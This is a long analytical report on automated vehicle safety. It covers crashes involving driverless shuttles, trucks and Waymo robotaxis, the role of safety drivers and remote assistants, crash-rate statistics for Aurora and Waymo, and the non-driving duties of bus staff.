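At the Tokyo Paralympics on 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette shuttle hit a visually impaired judo athlete at a junction without traffic lights. According to Toyota (2021), the shuttle was turning right when it detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator aboard judged the way was clear and set it moving again. The operator then began to slow the shuttle manually. The sensors detected a pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator applied the emergency brake as well, but the shuttle hit the athlete before it stopped.

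Toyota gave no timings. Its chief executive put the speed at about 1 or 2 km/h, according to The Drive's *Toyota Suspends All e-Palette Autonomous Service Following Pedestrian Crash*. At 2 km/h, the shuttle would travel just over half a metre per second, so if that figure is right, the athlete must have been very close when the operator and the shuttle began to brake. The operator had a better chance of preventing the collision earlier, by looking for longer while the shuttle was stationary. The athlete had cuts and bruises and, as BBC News' *Tokyo 2020* reported, had to withdraw from an event.

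Toyota and the police drew different conclusions. Toyota concluded that pedestrians, operators and guides had to work together to make such a junction safe. Only two guides were at the junction, and they had no adequate way to coordinate with the shuttle's operator. The organisers increased the number of guides at junctions from 6 to more than 20. Toyota added crew, increased the volume of the warning sound and gave operators manual control over speed and stopping.

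The Tokyo police blamed the operator's negligence and found nothing wrong with the vehicle, according to Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022). They classified the automation as Level 2, so they regarded the operator as the driver, and they sent the case to prosecutors in January 2022. A criminal investigation must establish whether a particular person committed an offence, so it is more likely than an inquiry into the whole junction to blame one person's mistake. Toyota also had reasons to prefer a broader explanation.

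### Whitby, 2021: a crash in manual mode

Police found that the attendant of an autonomous shuttle had been driving in manual mode when it crashed in Whitby, Ontario, on 16 December 2021. The shuttle veered across the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree, according to Today's Northumberland's *Durham Police* (2022). The attendant, who was alone aboard, suffered life-threatening injuries. Durham Region Transit's *Whitby Autonomous Vehicle Electric shuttle pilot conclusion* later reported that the shuttle was not in passenger service at the time, and that the attendant was expected to recover fully.

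The police established who was driving but not why the shuttle left the road, so their finding is poor evidence about how well people supervise an ADS. It does reveal a weakness in the manufacturer's arrangement of the controls. Global News quoted the police as saying that the systems that protected the shuttle from hazards in autonomous mode were disabled in manual mode. The attendant therefore lost that protection on taking over the driving, whereas the driver of a modern truck with automatic emergency braking keeps it.

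### The TuSimple truck, 2022: a late but useful rescue

The accident most relevant to highway freight took place on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, on 6 April 2022. A truck operated by TuSimple, an American developer of self-driving trucks, suddenly turned left across a lane and struck a concrete barrier. The safety driver and test engineer aboard were not hurt.

The two had tried to switch on the ADS before its computer was ready. The truck then carried out an old steering command. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, which cited a Wall Street Journal report on an internal TuSimple document, the command was two and a half minutes old and the system should have erased it. The safety driver took over the steering, but the left front tyre and the bodywork around it had already touched the barrier.

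No published timeline shows how many seconds the driver had. A truck travelling at 65 mph at an angle of five degrees to its lane moves sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, so it crosses an American highway lane in roughly a second and a half. The professional drivers on the German test track began to respond 0.84 seconds after their truck twitched. A person in the cab can therefore make a difference, but probably can't prevent all contact. The equipment would have delayed a remote driver by perhaps another half-second.

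TuSimple blamed the two people aboard for starting the system without completing its setup, according to KGUN 9's *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*. The two did make a mistake, but a well-designed truck would have refused to engage or at least ignored an expired command. Blaming human error also makes it easy to miss that the safety driver limited the damage.

TuSimple (2023) announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American trucking companies, had closed its investigation without a penalty and that NHTSA had not opened one. Neither decision establishes how much the software was to blame.

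### Austin, 2026: a wrong answer from Michigan

Time pressure played almost no part in the school bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an unoccupied Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction while the bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

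Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question about the bus's signals, and another car passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The ADS was doing the right thing before the assistant became involved. Staying where it was would have done little harm, and the assistant's answer removed the caution that was protecting the children. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain the answer, so it is not yet clear whether the pictures were poor, the assistant misread them or the way Waymo organised the work encouraged a hurried reply.

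Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so being at the scene did not guarantee a better decision. Still, a company can design its remote service to allow for mistakes. If a car has stopped for what may be a school bus, an unnecessary wait delays it by a minute or so, while a mistaken instruction to proceed may kill a child. That difference would justify asking for a second opinion before the car moves.

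The incident was part of a series. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January incident happened after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case on 25 March.

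Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* reports that the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. Koopman adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars until it had fixed the problem. A safety driver would have been well placed to intervene, because a stationary bus with flashing lights is visible for many seconds. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

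### Santa Monica, 2026: less than a second

Eleven days after the Austin incident, another Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the child got out of a queued car and hurried across the road from between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked automatically. The child fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

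Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph and estimates, using the company's own model, that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Assuming the car braked at 8 m/s², which is hard braking for a car, it slowed from 17 to 6 mph in about 0.6 seconds and 3.2 metres. At the same braking rate, the attentive human in Waymo's model would have braked for only about 1.2 metres before the impact.

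In the worked example, the equipment for remote driving adds a half-second delay, during which a car at 17 mph travels 3.8 metres. An equally alert remote driver would therefore have hit the child without slowing down. The remote assistant in Michigan had no part in the braking. After the collision, the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly. At 10 mph and with the same braking, the car would have stopped about 1.2 metres after its brakes took hold, and would probably not have reached the child. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It opened an investigation into whether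 the car had been cautious enough, and is also examining what Waymo did after the impact.

Good drivers prevent many accidents by slowing down before a hazard appears. Software can do this too, and improving how well it does so is more promising than trying to shorten reaction times. The NTSB and NHTSA have published only preliminary information about the collision, and neither has yet decided whether 17 mph was too fast.

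### California bans Waymo from freeways

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating or testing its cars on the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, which the DMV called an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action. Waymo had suspended its freeway service earlier in the year, and its cars still drive on ordinary streets.

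The same article reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Readers can infer little about safety from that share without knowing how many miles each company drove or who caused the crashes.

In a construction zone, a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request help, so a remote assistant will not know that anything is wrong. A safety driver could see the cones and signs well before reaching them, and so could a remote supervisor watching that car, though perhaps not one supervising many cars at once. Missing the closure would be more dangerous in a truck, because workers might be in the path of a forty-tonne vehicle at highway speed.

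### Fast incidents, stoppages and cases in between

These cases are better grouped by the time available than by type of vehicle, although some began as one kind of event and turned into another.

| Case | Time for a human to act | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 2 to 4 s | Fast incident |
| Las Vegas | 11 s after the shuttle stopped | Borderline |
| Columbus | None before the fall | Fast incident, then a stoppage |
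| Tokyo | No fixed limit before the restart, very little after it | Stoppage, then a fast incident |
| Whitby | Not established | Loss of control in manual driving |
| TuSimple | Probably 1 to 2 s | Fast incident |
| Austin | No fixed limit | Stoppage |
| Santa Monica | Less than 1 s | Fast incident, then a stoppage |
| California freeways | Probably many seconds | Neither |

Remote staff did not affect the outcome of any of the fast incidents. A person aboard did so once, when the TuSimple driver steered back from the barrier. The Tempe driver also had a real chance to affect the outcome, but the person aboard in Columbus did not.

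In the Tokyo and Austin stoppages, the automation had stopped for a good reason, and a person with time to check told it to continue. One of these people was aboard the vehicle and the other was in another state. Being close enough to see, or having enough time to think, is evidently not enough to prevent this mistake when the job is largely to get vehicles moving again.

The freeway incursions fit neither category because the cars kept driving while the danger developed over a longer period. Safety drivers who are still attentive should be most useful against slow failures like these.

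### Rescues that produce no report

These cases are a biased sample that makes safety drivers look almost useless, because an investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong. If a safety driver notices a cyclist whom the ADS has missed and brakes in time, no agency writes a report.

Suppose that an ADS makes 100 mistakes, each of which will cause a crash unless the safety driver corrects it. If safety drivers correct 95 of them, investigators will have five crashes to study. If safety drivers correct only 50, investigators will have 50. In both cases, the safety driver will have failed in 100% of the crashes investigated, so that percentage can't be used to estimate how often safety drivers correct mistakes.

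Uber's cars had driven the test route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash in Tempe, according to the NTSB's report. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software was not designed to anticipate. Some of those encounters presumably ended safely because a driver intervened, although others would have been harmless anyway.

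The report also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber. In one of the others, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Uber's lane, and the safety driver took control to avoid it and hit a parked car. The driver may well have prevented a head-on collision, but the report lists the event as a crash, and would probably not have included it if the parking space had been empty.

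Accident reports don't record the times an ADS braked successfully or a remote assistant answered correctly, because no accident followed. They also miss some of the remote assistants' mistakes. Koopman notes that most of the reports of vehicles illegally passing school buses came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record illegal passes. On a street without such a camera, a remote assistant's wrong answer may be recorded only in the company's own files.

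Those files could correct much of the bias. Uber's safety drivers could mark a takeover as "Critical" on a tablet if they had intervened in a potentially hazardous situation. Counting these takeovers would still overstate how many crashes the drivers prevented, because people sometimes intervene when the ADS would have handled the situation. To get an accurate number, a company would have to replay each takeover in simulation and check whether the vehicle would have hit anything if the driver had not intervened.

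## Buses and trucks in service, with and without people aboard

Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven as well as the number of accidents, and only fleets in service can supply that distance. By late 2026, some of Aurora's trucks and a small bus line in Finland were running with nobody in the driver's seat. Larger buses had made slower progress, and the best-known British projects never removed their safety drivers.

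### Buses with staff aboard

| Service | Vehicle | Route and speed | People aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVForth, Scotland, 2023 to 2025 | Full-size single-deck bus | 14 miles, up to 50 mph | Safety driver and attendant |
| Cambridge Connector, England | Single-deck bus | Park-and-ride and university sites | Safety driver |
| Punggol, Singapore | Shuttles for five or eight passengers | Fixed routes of roughly 10 to 12 km | Safety driver at launch |
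| Tampere, Finland | Small bus for 12 passengers | Feeder to a tram line, low speed | Nobody since June 2026 |
| Stavanger, Norway | 8.3-metre bus for up to 52 passengers | 2.6 km, 40 km/h | A helper, as of July 2026 |

CAVForth was the most ambitious of these services in speed and distance. The bus company Stagecoach ran five automated buses between a park-and-ride site in Fife and the western edge of Edinburgh, crossing the Forth Road Bridge in ordinary traffic. Each bus had a safety driver at the wheel and an attendant, known as the captain, who helped passengers with tickets and questions. The captain's job tested a role planned for a later stage, when one employee would staff the bus and be free to leave the cab.

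Stagecoach ended the service in February 2025 because too few people used it, but the closure is weak evidence of how well the buses drove. Each bus carried two members of staff, twice what an ordinary service needs, so automation raised the labour cost of every trip. Passengers' opinions of a service like this are hard to interpret, because someone who felt safe on board may have trusted the software, the safety driver or the captain, and might feel differently with only the software.

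The Cambridge Connector uses automation from Fusion Processing, the British company that also equipped the CAVForth buses, and began testing on public roads in 2025. Singapore's transport authority chose two local operators, Grab and ComfortDelGro, for the residential district of Punggol. They work with the Chinese developers WeRide and Pony.ai. Their vehicles are closer in size to a taxi than to a city bus, so good results there would be only limited evidence about a 12-metre bus with standing passengers.

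### Tampere and Stavanger

Line 301 in Tampere, which connects a residential area with a tram stop, is the clearest case of a bus service with no operator staff aboard. Tamminen's *Driverless robot bus* (2026) reports that the buses had carried a safety driver since November 2025 and that the city removed the driver on 24 June 2026. Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) confirms that service without a safety driver began on that date.

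Tampere dealt with the danger of sudden braking by requiring every passenger to sit and wear a seat belt. The city warns that the bus will stop very quickly if it has to and asks other road users to keep their distance. The seating rule is sensible, but it limits what can be learned from the service, because a city bus that took only 12 seated passengers could not replace an ordinary one at rush hour.

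Staff in a control room watch the Tampere buses in real time and can intervene. A permanent audio and video link connects them with the passengers. In the terms used so far, they are remote supervisors who also do some of an attendant's work. These duties can conflict, because a supervisor who is calming a frightened passenger on one bus is not watching the road ahead of another.

In Stavanger, an e-ATAK bus has carried passengers with a safety driver since 2022. The Turkish manufacturer Karsan makes the bus, and Adastec supplies the automation. Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* reports that in 2023 the route grew to include traffic lights and a tunnel about 800 metres long. The tunnel is a useful test because a remote operator needs a connection there and a stopped bus could strand up to 52 people inside.

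In April 2026, the Norwegian road authority gave the operators, Vy and Kolumbus, permission to run the bus without a safety driver on selected sections of the route. Reports differ on what followed. According to Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega*, which drew on the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, the bus carried passengers in normal traffic that month with nobody at the wheel, in a pilot that was to open to the public from May if it went well. Drones' *Autonomous public transportation* dates the start of regular driverless service to April.

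Passengers have travelled in the Stavanger bus with nobody at the wheel, but regular service without a driver had probably not begun by late July 2026, and it is unclear whether it has begun since. In May, electrive's *Autonomous bus without safety driver hits road in Norway* (2026) noted that the bus still needed preparation before it could operate. Karsan had been aiming to start in the third quarter, according to Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver*. In late July, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) still placed the start in the future. The claim to be first in Europe is also doubtful, because Tampere's buses had been running without a safety driver for four weeks by late July.

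The Stavanger plan also keeps people involved. Teknisk Ukeblad describes a helper who stays aboard and a control centre that has to approve lane changes, which makes the person in the control centre a decider in Koopman's scheme. This is a reasonable job for someone far away because a lane change can wait a few seconds for approval.

The Norwegian project has yet to grow beyond a single vehicle, according to Urban Transport Magazine, and one bus with a helper aboard and an operator in a control room saves no labour. The supplier of the control-room software expects large savings, and may be right. Its chief executive told Awan (2026), in *Norway launches autonomous bus operations without safety driver*, that one remote operator could support and oversee several vehicles at once, which would help places that cannot recruit drivers.

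Gry Johansen of the road authority told NRK that tests had shown that the bus reacted to pedestrians at crossings and behaved at least as well as a good driver. The tests covered situations the authority had thought to include. A pilot in Gothenburg is a reason to be cautious about places with more complicated traffic. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reports that the transport company Västtrafik gave up the city-centre pilot after a tram ran into the back of the bus about an hour into its service there. The project's manager concluded that traffic in the centre was too complex for the current technology.

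### Aurora's trucks

Aurora has the best-documented record of running heavy vehicles with nobody driving. Its announcements and the trade press give a running total of what it calls driverless miles and report several changes in who sat where in the vehicles.

| Date | Driverless miles so far | Who was in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | over 1,200 | An observer in the back seat on some trips |
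| 16 May 2025 | over 6,000 | Observer moves to the driver's seat |
| April 2026 | over 370,000 | Observer in the driver's seat |
| End of June 2026 | nearly 440,000 | Observer in the driver's seat |
| 22 July 2026 | not announced | Nobody in the front of the new trucks |
| 8 October 2026 | over 500,000 | Nobody in the front of the new trucks |

Aurora's service began between Dallas and Houston, and Aurora (2025) said it was the first company to run a commercial driverless service with heavy trucks on public roads. Barely two weeks later, the observer moved to the front at the request of Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer. Aurora's next trucks, made by International, run with the front row empty. A roadside-assistance specialist sometimes rides in the back, but TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) quotes an Aurora spokeswoman as saying that this person is not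 an observer.

In this count, "driverless" means that the software did all the driving, even if someone was in the cab. If observers rode in front from mid-May 2025 until the new trucks arrived, at most about 66,000 of the first 500,000 miles had nobody in the front seats. Aurora says the observers make no difference because they never drove. That is a fair argument about collisions, provided that no observer ever touched the controls.

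The evidence is weaker for stoppages. The observer was there partly to help with breakdowns, so those miles show little about how the service copes when a tyre bursts and nobody is aboard. TTNews reports that Aurora will send a member of its team in such a case. A truck that breaks down 200 miles from Fort Worth may therefore wait a long time. In July the company was still arranging for ordinary breakdown firms to do this work, and Lockridge reported that Aurora expected those arrangements to start later in the year.

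Aurora's routes have grown quickly. The company counts ten, but the published list has only five pairs of cities, so it evidently counts each direction separately. The longest route, between Fort Worth and Phoenix, is about 1,000 miles, further than one person may legally drive without a long rest. Aurora estimates that skipping the rest can cut the journey time nearly in half.

Weather has limited the trucks more than distance has. Aurora acknowledged that bad weather limited its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. A software release in early 2026 allowed the trucks to drive in rain, fog and strong wind. Much of the early mileage was therefore driven in weather that is also easier for human drivers.

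Aurora says its latest laser sensor has a range of one kilometre, which allows more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed. In the worked example, the ADS needed only 110 metres to stop a truck travelling at 65 mph, so it should be able to stop for a stationary vehicle on a straight, open road if the software recognises it. The extra range does not help when a car cuts in 20 metres ahead or a crest hides the end of a traffic jam.

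Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the trucks also cannot sound their horns by themselves. This is a real problem, since the shuttle in Las Vegas spent 11 seconds in front of a reversing truck without anyone using its horn, but it looks like one of the easier ones to fix.

Aurora's fleet is still small, and the company plans to expand it from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of 2026, according to the same article. On 28 October, according to Land Line, just over 20 more trucks had been built and were about to join the fleet, and the company expected to reach a rate of 20 a week in early December. Even a full month at that rate would add fewer than 90 trucks, so Aurora would have needed about 60 more in November to reach its target.

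### Kodiak and Bot Auto

Kodiak, a Californian developer, first ran trucks with nobody aboard on private roads in the oilfields of West Texas, where they carried sand at low speeds and in little traffic. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in September 2026 that Kodiak's trucks were completing the run between Dallas and Houston on public highways without the "safety observer" taking control, and that the company planned to remove this person by the end of the year. In California, where Kodiak hauls produce between Fresno and Los Angeles, a safety driver remains behind the wheel.

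Kodiak's safety observer can take control of the truck and is therefore a safety driver, despite the title. Aurora says its observer does not take control. Comparisons of the two companies' records have to allow for this difference, because a run on which a safety driver did nothing is good evidence about the software but still had a backup that an empty cab lacks.

Bot Auto, a Houston company, went straight to running without anyone aboard. In July 2025 it sent a truck with an empty cab and, it said, no remote driver between two freight depots in Houston. Its founder, Xiaodi Hou, had earlier co-founded TuSimple, whose truck hit the barrier in Tucson. The run shows that the company was confident enough to try, but one short trip is almost no evidence of safety, for reasons that the arithmetic of Aurora's much longer record makes clear.

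### What seven companies told a senator

Vehicles with nobody aboard depend on remote assistants for whatever the software cannot resolve, and companies publish little about this work. The best source is Senator Markey's February 2026 inquiry, in which he asked seven companies, among other things, how long information takes to travel between vehicle and assistant.

| Company | Average delay, one way | Worst case, one way |
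|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | refused or gave no figure | refused or gave no figure |
| Tesla | refused or gave no figure | refused or gave no figure |

Aurora, the only one of the seven companies whose main business is heavy trucks, did not disclose its connection delay, so the inquiry produced no figure for the vehicles that take longest to stop. The omission is reasonable in one respect, since a slow connection to assistants who only give advice should lengthen a trip without making it less safe. But if the delay matters so little, Aurora seems to have little reason not to publish it.

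The average signal delays also matter less than they seem to, because an assistant takes far longer to read the scene than the signal takes to arrive. The time from a vehicle's request to the assistant's answer would be much more informative, and worst cases would be more informative than averages. The table gives a worst case only for May Mobility and Zoox.

All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey regards as hiding the true level of autonomy. A truck that needs help once every 100 miles would need it about ten times between Fort Worth and Phoenix, while one that needs help once every 10,000 miles would usually finish the trip without any. The two would have very different staffing needs, and without the companies' figures an outsider cannot tell which one is on the road.

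A low count would be ambiguous, though. A vehicle that rarely requests help may be very capable, or it may fail to detect when it needs help, like the Waymo cars that drove into construction zones. If regulators rewarded low counts, companies could improve their scores by making their vehicles request help less readily. The count would be more useful if companies also published how often the answers to those requests were wrong.

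The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also objects to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines. Waymo told the senator that overseas assistants make up half of its remote workforce, and that they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Their connection is 100 milliseconds slower each way than that of their American colleagues, which is trivial for a car waiting at the kerb. Knowledge of local rules seems a better reason for concern, since assistants need it to answer questions about school buses. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

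Several companies told the office that their vehicles head for a safe stop when they cannot reach an assistant in time. The office takes this as an admission that the vehicles rely on remote help in dangerous situations. It is better described as a sensible precaution. But the office is right that the precaution depends on the vehicle being able to get off the road without advice, which is the weakness Brettin and colleagues pointed out.

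### What 500,000 miles can prove

Half a million miles is far too few to judge how often a truck kills someone, though it is more than most truck drivers cover in four years.

Suppose that a certain kind of event happens at an average rate of r per mile, and that events occur independently. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then

P = e^(−rn)

Setting P to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, r is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 500,000, the upper bound is 6 events per million miles, or 600 per 100 million. A clean record of that length rules out only rates above this bound, with 95% confidence.

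Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, gave rough figures for the crash rate of human truck drivers in testimony to Congress. About 5,800 people died in crashes involving large trucks in 2021, there are about 500,000 truck crashes a year, and trucks drive 195 billion miles.

| Event | Rate for human-driven trucks | Expected in 500,000 miles | Event-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
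| Death | about 3 per 100 million miles | 0.015 | 100 million |
| Crash of any kind | about 2.6 per million miles | 1.3 | 1.2 million |

These rates are approximate. They are several years old and are based on deaths, whereas official rates are based on fatal crashes. The mileage also seems to cover only trucks that pull trailers, while the deaths include those involving other large trucks. Dividing by the miles driven by all large trucks would probably roughly halve the fatal rate and double the distance needed to 200 million miles.

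Even at the higher rate, the upper bound for Aurora is 200 times the human figure. An average human-driven fleet would have a 98.5% chance of covering 500,000 miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have an 86% chance. So one would expect no deaths so far whether the software is excellent or rather bad.

It is also hard to prove that a good system is safe. If driverless trucks caused half as many deaths as human-driven ones, they would have only a 22% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the distance needed for proof to about 158 million miles. At Aurora's pace up to October 2026, 100 million miles would take nearly 290 years. At 200,000 miles per truck per year, 200 trucks would take two and a half years, and the 30,000 that Aurora hopes to have on the road by 2030 would take six days.

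The fleet has to become large before its record can show whether it kills fewer people. Until then, the case for safety needs other evidence, and Aurora relies on tests. It had run 2.7 million of them by May 2025, and more than four million went into the software release of early 2026. Tests can cover rare dangers that a truck might not meet in a million miles, but only those that someone has imagined.

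Ordinary crashes are frequent enough to allow a comparison after fewer miles. At the human rate, a truck fleet would have slightly more than one crash in 500,000 miles, so a fleet with none in 1.2 million miles could fairly be said to have beaten the average. But that comparison needs a count of every crash, and the figure Aurora reported at 370,000 miles, "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions", leaves out any crashes not attributed to its system.

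Aurora's count of zero collisions leaves out any that the company attributes to somebody else. Urmson's 500,000 truck crashes include those that truck drivers did not cause, so comparing the two figures would be unfair to human drivers. Attribution is also a matter of judgement. If a truck brakes sharply for a plastic bag and a car runs into its trailer, the police will probably blame the car's driver, although a better driver would not have braked for the bag. Aurora may well have had no collisions of any kind, and if so, it would be simpler and more persuasive to say that.

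The comparison should also be with driving in similar conditions. Aurora's trucks spend most of their time on interstate highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and in 2025 they often stayed parked in bad weather. An average crash rate that includes icy mountain roads and crowded city streets is too low a standard for them.

### Waymo's crash rates

Only Waymo has driven far enough without anyone aboard for outsiders to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The latest independent comparison is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

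ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* also reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower. The study compared Waymo with people driving in the same areas and years, and counted crashes regardless of fault, which is stricter than counting only attributed collisions.

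The hardest part was deciding which crashes to count, because companies with automated vehicles have to report small bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. The IIHS researchers read the federal reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes. That judgement could be wrong, but the true number of reportable crashes would have to be more than three times their estimate for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

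Chance is not a good explanation either. A rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles means about 64 crashes, which puts the true rate between roughly 1.0 and 1.6. Fifty million miles is still too few to estimate the death rate with much precision.

Raw counts can give the opposite impression. L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with 186 more in 2026 by early October. Waymo also put many more cars on the road in that time. Of the 186 crashes in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury. Waymo's own latest figure is more favorable than the institute's. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company put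 its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers.

The study of Waymo's vehicles is the strongest evidence so far that a vehicle with no safety driver aboard, and only remote assistants on call, can be safer than a human driver. Those assistants do not brake for pedestrians, so almost all of the improvement must come from the software. Running a service without a safety driver is therefore not reckless in itself. Whether it is reckless depends on how good the ADS is, and Waymo's is good in the places where the study measured it.

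Waymo's results vary between cities, however. According to ConsumerAffairs, its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, although the sample there was small. When one company's results vary this much with the same kind of car, it would be rash to assume that another company's software will do as well in a forty-tonne truck.

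The human drivers in the comparison also differ. Waymo's cars are compared with everyone on the road, including teenagers, drunk drivers and people who are texting. Bus and truck drivers are trained professionals, and many modern trucks also have automatic emergency braking. A driverless truck that crashes half as often as the general public might therefore be no safer than the trucks of a good haulage company.

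Part of Waymo's advantage comes from braking sooner than a person would, and a heavy vehicle loses some of that advantage. In Santa Monica, the Waymo shed about 11 mph in roughly three metres before it touched the child. A bus with equally quick software would have covered much of that distance before the air pressure rose in its brakes. By the figures used earlier, it would have hit the child at about 15 to 17 mph, hardly slower than it was going before.

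A comparison of crash rates like the institute's also leaves out people who are hurt without a crash, such as standing passengers who fall when a bus brakes hard. Bus companies would have to record falls per million miles as well as collisions, for both automated and ordinary buses, before anyone could say which was safer for the people inside.

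## The work drivers do besides driving

Bus drivers prevent some falls by waiting for elderly passengers to sit down before pulling away. Software that drives well in traffic can still leave the stop too soon. Truck drivers also have duties besides driving, such as checking the load. When no staff are aboard, a machine, a remote operator or a member of the public has to do this work, or it does not get done.

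### Sixty-six roles

The most detailed study of these duties on passenger vehicles is *Automated Passenger Services* (Knightley and Avis, 2024), which TRL, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, carried out for the Department for Transport. It lists what drivers of buses, coaches and private hire cars do for their passengers, and assesses whether anything else could do it.

The team read 47 papers from a new literature search, 28 from earlier work and nine less formal sources. Fourteen people attended its two online roundtables, one with transport operators and one with accessibility and safety organisations. The team also held ten interviews with 13 people, including government officials and representatives of manufacturers and technology companies.

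The resulting list has 66 roles, of which 38 concern safety or physical access. The report's summary gives 56 roles for bus drivers and 51 for coach drivers, although a later chapter gives 58 for coaches. The team then rated how feasible it would be to fill each role without a driver or attendant aboard.

| Rating | Feasibility without staff aboard | Roles | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Fairly easy | 24 | Taking fares, lowering a wheelchair ramp |
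| Yellow | Possible, with problems to solve | 21 | Noticing people who want to board, deterring bad behaviour |
| Orange | Difficult | 15 | Medical emergencies, securing wheelchairs, managing an evacuation |
| Red | Not possible at present | 6 | Listed below |

The main report discusses only three of the six red roles in detail: overcrowding, steadiness and mobility aids. For the other three, the table lists the reasons the report gives for roles of the same kind.

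| Red role | Why it needs someone aboard |
|---|---|
| Preventing overcrowding | Passengers can easily ignore an announcement asking some of them to get off |
| Checking that everyone is steady before pulling away | Cameras may misjudge people with an unusual gait or poor balance, and passengers may block the view |
| Making sure people leave at the stop they paid for | Somebody has to enforce the rule, and a notice has less authority than a person |
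| Noticing a reason to stop, such as a fight, a fire or a lost child | It takes judgement, and nobody can program every situation in advance |
| Noticing that it is unsafe to stop somewhere, for instance because of a fight | It takes the same kind of judgement |
| Helping passengers in and out with crutches or other mobility aids | It takes physical help, and the team found no alternative |

The colours measure feasibility, not importance, so catching passengers who stay on past the stop they paid for is red, while recognising a seizure is orange. Two of the red roles look more feasible than their rating suggests. Knightley and Avis describe cameras that might judge whether passengers are steady, and point out that trains run without anyone checking steadiness or overcrowding. Changing the rules can also remove some of the need for such checks, as Tampere's seat-belt rule does.

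The need for physical help is harder to avoid. Knightley and Avis class help with mobility aids as an exceptional circumstance, but by their figures 24% of people in the UK have a disability and 47% of those have impaired mobility, which is about one person in nine. Blind and partially sighted people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of driverless cars, said they would feel most vulnerable without a sighted companion when finding the vehicle, boarding and getting out.

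Some of the green ratings seem too generous. Automatic ramps exist, but a government interviewee warned that they are prone to failure. If one fails, a driver can often fold out a ramp by hand, but a wheelchair user at a stop with no staff would be left behind.

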